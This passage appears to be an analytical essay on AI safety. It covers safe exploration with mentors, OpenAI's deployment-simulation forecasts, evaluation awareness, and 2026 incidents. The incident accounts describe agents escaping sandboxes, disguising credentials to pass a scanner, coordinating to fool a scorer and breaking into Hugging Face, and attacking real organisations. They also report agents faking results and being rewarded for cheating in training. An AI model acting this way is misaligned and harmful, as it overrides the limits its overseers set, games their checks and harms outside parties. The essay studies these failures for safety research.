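All the guarantees that rely on a mentor compare the agent to that mentor. If the mentor is only 99.9% safe per step, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.00005, so an agent can match the mentor and still be nearly certain to fail. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

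The mentor only has to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think this matters in complex environments, where people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. Someone who has never been in the study can still tell the robot to leave the papers alone. In many states that no human has encountered, "stop and put everything back" is probably a good answer.

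But it isn't always available. An agent might ask for help halfway through moving a hospital's records to a system it designed, when stopping, going on and going back all carry risks that no person on hand understands. A more capable policy will reach more states like this, because it can carry out plans that people can't follow. The mentor can also be an AI that people already trust, but someone must first establish that this older, less capable AI is safe in states it has probably never reached.

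Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the agent away from such states. True rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If the best total it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, so that the agent can learn from them.

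Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. They also prove that the agent's own choices won't cause a sufficiently simple kind of event until a mentor has caused it. For example, if no mentor has ever forced a lock, and "a lock has been forced" is simple enough to count, the agent won't be the first to force one.

The random handovers become rarer only slowly, and each one lasts longer than the last. At step one million, with a discount factor of 0.99, the published schedule has a 1% chance per step of starting a handover, which lasts about 230 steps. Mentors would therefore still be in control roughly 70% of the time.

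An agent like this can outperform its mentors by making better use of the kinds of state they have already shown it. But it can't reach new kinds of state, at least not simple ones, until a mentor has reached them first. This limits the agent, because reaching new states is a large part of what makes a successor more capable.

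## Can simulated deployments supply the missing situations?

An agent that waits for a mentor to go first gives up much of what makes a more capable policy useful. Developers can instead put the new policy into a simulated copy of the world before release, where losing a manuscript does no harm, and either measure its behavior or train it there. Either way, they must choose which situations the copy contains, and the obvious source is the record of the previous policy.

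### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for the language models behind ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The developers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user.
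2. The candidate, which is the model they are thinking of releasing, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another language model grades each reply for every misbehaviour on a fixed list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast rate.
5. After the release, the developers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

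For the cleaning robot, this would mean picking random moments from last month's recordings, placing the new robot in each one and watching what it does next.

Let *Y* be the old model, *X* the candidate, and *D* with the subscript *Y* the distribution of conversation openings recorded with the old model. If *g* is 1 when the grader flags reply *a* to opening *h*, and 0 otherwise, the forecast is

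$$r(X\to Y)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_Y,\;a\sim X}\left[\,g(h,a)\,\right]$$

The true rate after release is the same average, taken over the openings that *X* will encounter. The forecast therefore combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states, as the small-step training algorithms do, and it is reliable only if the two sets of openings are similar.

The candidate also writes only one reply, so the developers don't see how the conversation would have continued after it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

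### How good were the forecasts?

The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing search results. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the release but before any member had looked at the outcomes. It made the earlier forecasts in retrospect.

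Developers deciding on a release will want to know whether a misbehaviour is about to become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test for this uses difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and it covers nine of the content categories. Across three changes of model, there were 27 changes in the rate of misbehaviour in these categories, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they had produced no recorded failures and so couldn't show any change. Across all 27 changes, simulation predicted 20 correctly and the difficult prompts 16.

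Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. These are five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
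| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, because the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have given an estimate about three times too low.

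Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than this assumption of unchanged rates. It scored better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, and that the simulation's own bias matters most in those cases. The average also depends heavily on single categories. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation's average would have been better than the baseline's.

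A method that does better mainly when rates change is more useful for safety than its overall average would imply. But developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, and any one forecast is hard to rely on because forecasts are occasionally off by a factor of 21.

### Outdated openings and unfaithful surroundings

A forecast can go wrong because the old openings differ from the new ones, or because the simulation treats the candidate differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separate the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. With *X* for GPT-5.4 and *Y* for GPT-5.2, the full error is a product:

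$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to Y)}=\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X\to Y)}$$

The first factor compares real use with a replay by the same model from the same kind of openings, so only the surroundings differ. The second factor keeps the model and surroundings the same, so only the openings differ. The two factors can offset each other. For example, if the surroundings halve a rate and the old openings double it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

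The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If they had been perfectly faithful, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves users, a problem they have since corrected.

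This result is encouraging for engineers, but it provides little evidence about a more capable successor. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models, and people probably brought them much the same requests. The study also excluded business accounts, the Codex coding agent, other companies' software and conversations with attached files, which are some of the places where a new ability would be most likely to change what people ask for.

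Ordinary chat seems to change slowly. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The WildChat openings came from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but were still somewhat useful for forecasting how models several generations later would behave.

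However, Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a step-change in affordances, the things a model can do in its surroundings. The locked study is such a case. The old robot's recordings contain many moments in the corridor, and placing the new robot in those moments would show developers that it reaches for the handle, which is useful to know. But the recordings almost never show the room behind the door, so a faithful replay cannot reconstruct it.

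### Rare failures

Even without new affordances, a replay can find only failures that occur in its sample. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more than one occurrence. For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind. It concludes that none occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. A misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 30 times in every million replies. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment that the team knows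 of from the period, and the audit would have caught it before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect.

Developers could sample more heavily from openings that tend to produce failures and then correct the estimate for this bias. Williams and colleagues think this may help with rare failures, but not with failures that arise from new affordances and aren't triggered by old openings.

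### Agents with tools

An agent that uses tools can diverge far from the recorded conversation in a single turn. It may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times before it answers, and each result depends on the state of other computers at that moment. Developers usually can't reconstruct all of that state. They could connect the candidate to the live systems instead, but then it could leak real data or delete real files during a test meant to check for that behavior.

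OpenAI's way around this dilemma is to have a second language model play the tools. When the candidate sends a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. The simulator could consult

- the original run, including its tool results and any connection failures,
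- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands,
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses,
- network services that it could read but not change.

A judge model then saw the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and had to pick the real ending. A judge that can't tell them apart will pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them.

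This is a strong result, but it measures how convincing the simulation is to GPT-5.4, which served as judge, and a plausible response can still be wrong. The team also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and got rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The most useful aids to the simulator also depend on the old policy having already reached the same situations. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. If the new model opens a system that no agent has opened before, the simulator has to make up what is inside. For agents, then, an outdated record makes the simulated environment less faithful, and the two kinds of error are no longer easy to separate.

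OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using the method on a newer and much more capable model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge took Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. Serious misbehaviour was defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

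In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The simulation therefore showed an agent gaining access that nobody had told it to seek, without harming anyone. OpenAI also reports that Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although most other kinds of flag became rarer. Credentials give an agent access to new states, so this increase deserves more attention than its share of all flags suggests.

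The fall in serious flags is probably real, but it warrants caution because the monitor judges misbehaviour largely from the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The same system card finds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

### Simulated people

To simulate more than one turn, developers also need a user for the model to talk to, and another language model usually plays that role. *τ*-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, works this way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously.

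*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Testing with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

These are errors in simulating people as they are now. A more capable agent may also change what people do, as with the family that stops tidying and starts a playgroup. Developers can't check whether a simulation predicts such changes correctly until real families have made them.

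Simulation can still be a good first filter. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations. The tests use invented responses in place of calls to tools that could change an account. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before any customer encountered them. Nubank bases its deployment decisions, however, on results with real customers.

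### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

A simulation may look unrealistic to the model even if its designers find it realistic. Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell, or reasons, that it is being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because it thinks its actions there don't matter.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The team also found metagaming, which is reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat the answer, in 62 to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real traffic. The rate in simulated deployments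 was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the cues. But if no model has reached a state, there is no real conversation to replay, so someone has to invent one to test behaviour in that state.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows why an invented situation is harder to disguise. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had language models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research, while a second model played the users and the tools. They distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as a tool that returns odd results, from awareness that comes from the task.

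To test the environment alone, the researchers took ordinary coding tasks from the institute's own work and ran them in their simulation. Models asked to pick out the simulated version did little better than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high. Without being asked, the Opus preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

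Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they say the models' awareness of being tested complicates this result. Better engineering can make the test environment more realistic, but a high-stakes task will still look suspicious as long as models meet such tasks mainly in tests. Souly and colleagues point out that if real deployments contained the same tasks, the models would be just as suspicious there, and the tests would still be representative. This is a fair point about tasks already in use, but it doesn't help before the first deployment with such tasks, when developers need to know how the models will behave.

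#### Realism against newer models

Newer models seem to be better at telling simulations from real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models one transcript of a simulated audit and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulation half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the standard audits in 14% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. In a separate comparison of three Claude models, the small Haiku 4.5 picked the audits 66% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 12% and Opus 4.7 3%.

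Ahlqvist and colleagues then used more computation at each step of the audit. The simulating model drafted four versions of its next action and revised each twice using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and that copy then chose the most realistic version. This raised the win rates to 23% for Gemini, 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 7% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Running the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation, also helped in most cases.

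A large gap remained even on ordinary tasks. When the team re-created 50 real coding sessions, neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues' best result on ordinary tasks was an accuracy of 62%, which corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different simulations and prompts, but it gives no reason to think that simulators are keeping up.

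Each revision to make the audit more realistic also tended to move it away from the situation it was supposed to test, because that situation was one of the things that made the audit look like a test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5, though much less with the other three models. This is a problem for simulating a successor's new states, because a simulation becomes more realistic as it stays closer to recorded use, but it then contains fewer new states.

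Models can show evaluation awareness in replays too. In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had shown such awareness. That is somewhat reassuring, but no one can exclude the cases in which a model noticed the test without writing it down, because Ahlqvist and colleagues say unwritten awareness can't yet be measured directly.

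Outside testers had more trouble with wholly invented scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, according to OpenAI. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked simulated software suppliers that were outside its assigned task, and it often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute couldn't say how far this influenced the attacks, so the bad result was also hard to interpret.

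### Training inside a simulation

When developers use a simulation only to measure a fixed policy, an error in the simulator matters only if the policy happens to encounter it. But if they train the policy there, every update moves it towards whatever the simulator scores highly, including states that score highly only because the simulator is wrong.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained networks on recordings of a walking four-legged robot, ANYmal D, to predict what would happen next, so that the networks could serve as simulators. Their predictions were accurate on recordings they had not seen. But policies trained in these simulators fell in all 80 episodes of a separate test with physics, after falling in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the simulators.

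None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so the simulators had learned nothing about what falling looks like. During training, the policies drifted toward movements whose results the simulators overestimated. These policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that worked. Even with the true history of a run, the simulators predicted at most 12% of imminent falls.

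Most people would want data from robots that walk well, and that data was good enough for measuring ordinary walking. For training, though, it had the same kind of gap as the old cleaning robot's record, which didn't cover the locked study.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends first checking whether a learned simulator ranks policies in the same order as real robots do. It also proposes a harder test, letting a policy search for the simulator's mistakes, which can reveal errors that comparison with recordings misses. Language models that simulate environments have similar weaknesses. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how their responses drift away from any real environment as an agent explores states the models were never trained on. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents trained in such an environment optimise for corrupted rewards.

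### Do the gains hold in real use?

Despite these problems, training in generated environments often works. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, trained agents entirely in environments simulated by a language model. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, simulated training beat training in the real environment, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, perhaps because the simulated feedback was more consistent. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) started agents on synthetic experience and then moved them to real environments. These agents performed over 40% better than agents trained only in real environments, with less than a tenth of the real data.

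Other groups generate working software, so a program, rather than a language model, determines what each action does. *Agent World Model* (2026) generates 1,000 everyday environments backed by databases, and agents trained only in these improved on three benchmarks built by others. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generates copies of apps and tests the trained agents on the real ones. Its best model succeeded in 48.99% of synthetic tasks and 42.28% of real ones, a modest drop, and training in the copies again beat training in the noisy real apps.

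The content of the environment can be entirely fictional. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), fixed rules generate worlds with invented people and facts, and agents learn to answer questions by searching for documents in these worlds. The agents also got better at searching for real information. Since the fictional worlds share no facts with the real one, the agents must have learned general skills, such as breaking a question into parts.

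This is good evidence against the view that a policy needs training data from every state it will meet. But both worlds required the same skill and had the same standard of success. A robot that learned to tidy imaginary rooms might well tidy the study efficiently, when it shouldn't tidy the papers at all. Similarity to the training tasks matters for skills too. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) checked generated websites for faults before training agents on them. Training on checked rather than unchecked websites raised success by 16.5 and 14.2 percentage points on two outside benchmarks that resembled the training tasks, but by only 6.2 points on one that resembled them less.

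Most of these results also come from benchmarks that measure whether agents complete tasks. There is much less evidence on whether safe behaviour learned in a generated environment holds in real use. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) builds environments to train safe behaviour. It starts with a harmless task, adds an attack such as an attempt to mislead the agent, and uses the resulting runs to train agents to refuse or ask for confirmation. A server can keep 1,000 of these environments active in less than 2.5 gigabytes of memory, so the number of simulated situations is hardly a constraint, but somebody still has to think of the situations and what could go wrong in them.

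Generated data can also teach things that nobody put there on purpose. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic records of agents at work, some of which shut down other agents' processes or used resources without permission. The trained model behaved worse in unrelated tests of scheming and other misalignment, even when Dixit removed every hostile action from the records before training. Dixit attributes this to traces of the generating model's own dispositions, which remained in the records but weren't revealed by inspecting individual actions. This is one small study, but it suggests a risk in using today's models to write the situations that later models will learn from.

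## What happened when agents reached situations outside their tests?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents got into real computer systems that nobody had meant to include in their training or tests. Developers and investigators have described what the agents did there and, in some cases, the training behind it. The cases are few and uncontrolled, and the developers wrote most of the accounts, but this is probably the best evidence so far of what capable agents do in states that no one planned for.

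The accounts describe two kinds of failure. Containment fails when an agent reaches a system that its designers meant to keep it out of. Training coverage fails when the agent then acts badly because its training contained nothing like that situation. In the flat, a weak lock on the study door would be a failure of containment, and a robot that throws away the manuscript because it has never seen one would be a failure of coverage.

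### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to block outside access. In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the public benchmark's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then got out and posted its work to GitHub.

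Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, so tests on them couldn't show what a model would do after getting past it.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was trivial, and the other participants presumably welcomed the idea, but retraining could not have undone its spread.

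In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised an access credential to get through and openly wrote that it was doing so. OpenAI's controls checked each action separately, and each one could look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads a whole run and can stop it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed case was a command that timed out, but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. OpenAI also says that doing better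 on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 20 July, the day OpenAI published that post, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, but the break-in came from a research evaluation.

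OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an evaluation in which agents took ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was meant to work alone, without direct internet access, but all of them could install software through the same internal package store, Artifactory.

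| 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Probed the store during training runs and left notes there for one another | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | A team noticed notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Rebuilt it and blocked the routes used |
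| 7–8 July | Reached the internet by a new route and started a new message board | Resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Regained administrator access in a separate test | Stopped ExploitGym and connected its agents with the break-in |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The repair of early July lasted less than two days because it closed only the routes that agents had already used, and they found another. The developers reset the sandbox for each run but not the shared store, which agents could also change, so material from earlier agents stayed there. On 19 July, agents running a different model found some of that material and used it to regain administrator access.

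The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents. During those four days, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

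### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

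The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out the answers to their tasks. But they expected the scorer to reject any answer not obtained in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

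METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Developers could have tested one isolated agent thousands of times without producing this situation, because it arose only when many agents were writing to the same board. This is a clear example of agent-induced distribution shift, in which the number of copies running mattered as much as the ability of each one.

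### What the agents had practised

It would be easy to conclude that these agents had simply reached states absent from their training data. That is only partly true. The main model behind the attack trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board and reaching the internet through the store. OpenAI's review of past training runs also found that training had rewarded similar conduct:

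- One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received a positive reward.
- Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but had no tool for doing so. It took full control of its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward as well.

Over one training run, agents probed outside the task more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behaviour began with legitimate training, in which agents used an approved tool to collaborate and performed better as a result. It says the message board then took the models outside the typical distribution of that training.

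The training data contained blocked tasks, a shared store and notes from other agents, but it lacked a correct judgement of what the agents did in those states. More on-policy data with the same rewards would have strengthened the behaviour, as it would for a robot still rewarded for clearing the study floor.

Faulty tasks made the problem worse. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent that can't succeed in the intended way has more reason to look for states its designers didn't plan for.

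### An open path at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, about 1 in 23,500, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. These runs affected three organisations, with the earliest case in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in.

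The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet. The models got into real systems with basic techniques, and they didn't have to break out of the test environment to do it.

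Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the targets were real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Its package ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model had already broken into its target when it concluded that the target was real and stopped. The models had mistaken real systems for part of a test, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness.

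Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. The models had interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

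The company paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it asked outside testers to check that every task can be solved. It also asked them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, because that statement would be false and may mislead the model if somebody has left a connection open, while the instruction would still apply.

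### Internet access on purpose

From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether agents with permission to use the internet could solve cyber security challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that all 19 came from a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

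In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept its code. According to Scientific American, the maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Some agents left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, as had happened in OpenAI's package store. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the people the agents had contacted.

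### Containment or training?

The institute's case best separates failures of containment from failures of conduct. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the only failure was in the agents' conduct. But the case doesn't show why they behaved that way. Their training may have lacked situations with real bystanders, or it may have included them but rewarded the wrong actions. In its technical paper, as quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the institute also calls it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

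Containment clearly failed at Anthropic, and the false instructions make the models' conduct harder to interpret. The newest of the three models behaved best, which is encouraging, but they faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

Both kinds of failure occurred at OpenAI. Better isolation would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed what they tried to do. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's later review of its own records, which can show that bad conduct increased while it was earning rewards, but not how the model would have acted without those rewards. METR couldn't settle the question either, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour originated in training, and the investigators couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could also redact non-public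 information from the investigators' account, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions noted in it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

Anthropic came closer to testing the cause by deliberately training a large model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating. In simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked the systems of outside organisations. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce conduct like that seen in July, even in situations the training never included. The experiment doesn't show how much of the real conduct came from rewarded cheating, and Anthropic says that cheating in training was not the only cause.

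To separate the causes of a real incident, investigators would need the kind of access METR has since asked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside researchers run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

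### Learning from failures that people survive

OpenAI argues from its experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited use, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong and repair the model before widening access. This approach, called iterative deployment, allows for new states but depends on the first failures in them being small enough to survive and study.

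The summer's events support this argument. OpenAI noticed its long-running model's failures, paused the model and turned the failures into tests. After the break-in, it added independent layers of network isolation and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It also set out to train models on more situations involving other agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Other companies learned from the incident too. Anthropic, for example, might not have found its own cases without OpenAI's disclosure.

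The break-in arguably revealed little about OpenAI's public products. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public products. The original evaluation was in this sense outside the deployment distribution. But for a company like Hugging Face, a developer's own training and testing are real use. With tens of thousands of agents, even a hundredfold reduction may leave a few that misbehave, and it took only one to start the message board.

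The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that developers will notice failures in time. OpenAI stopped the main model 78 days after the first of the May incidents. Under the low-stakes condition, this was a long retraining delay, and it was worse than a simple delay because training kept rewarding similar conduct. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly reply that staff had seen several of the warnings and that better procedures would have led them to act. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. But OpenAI already knew the details of the breach when it claimed that its monitoring would have caught it, and the next incident may look different.

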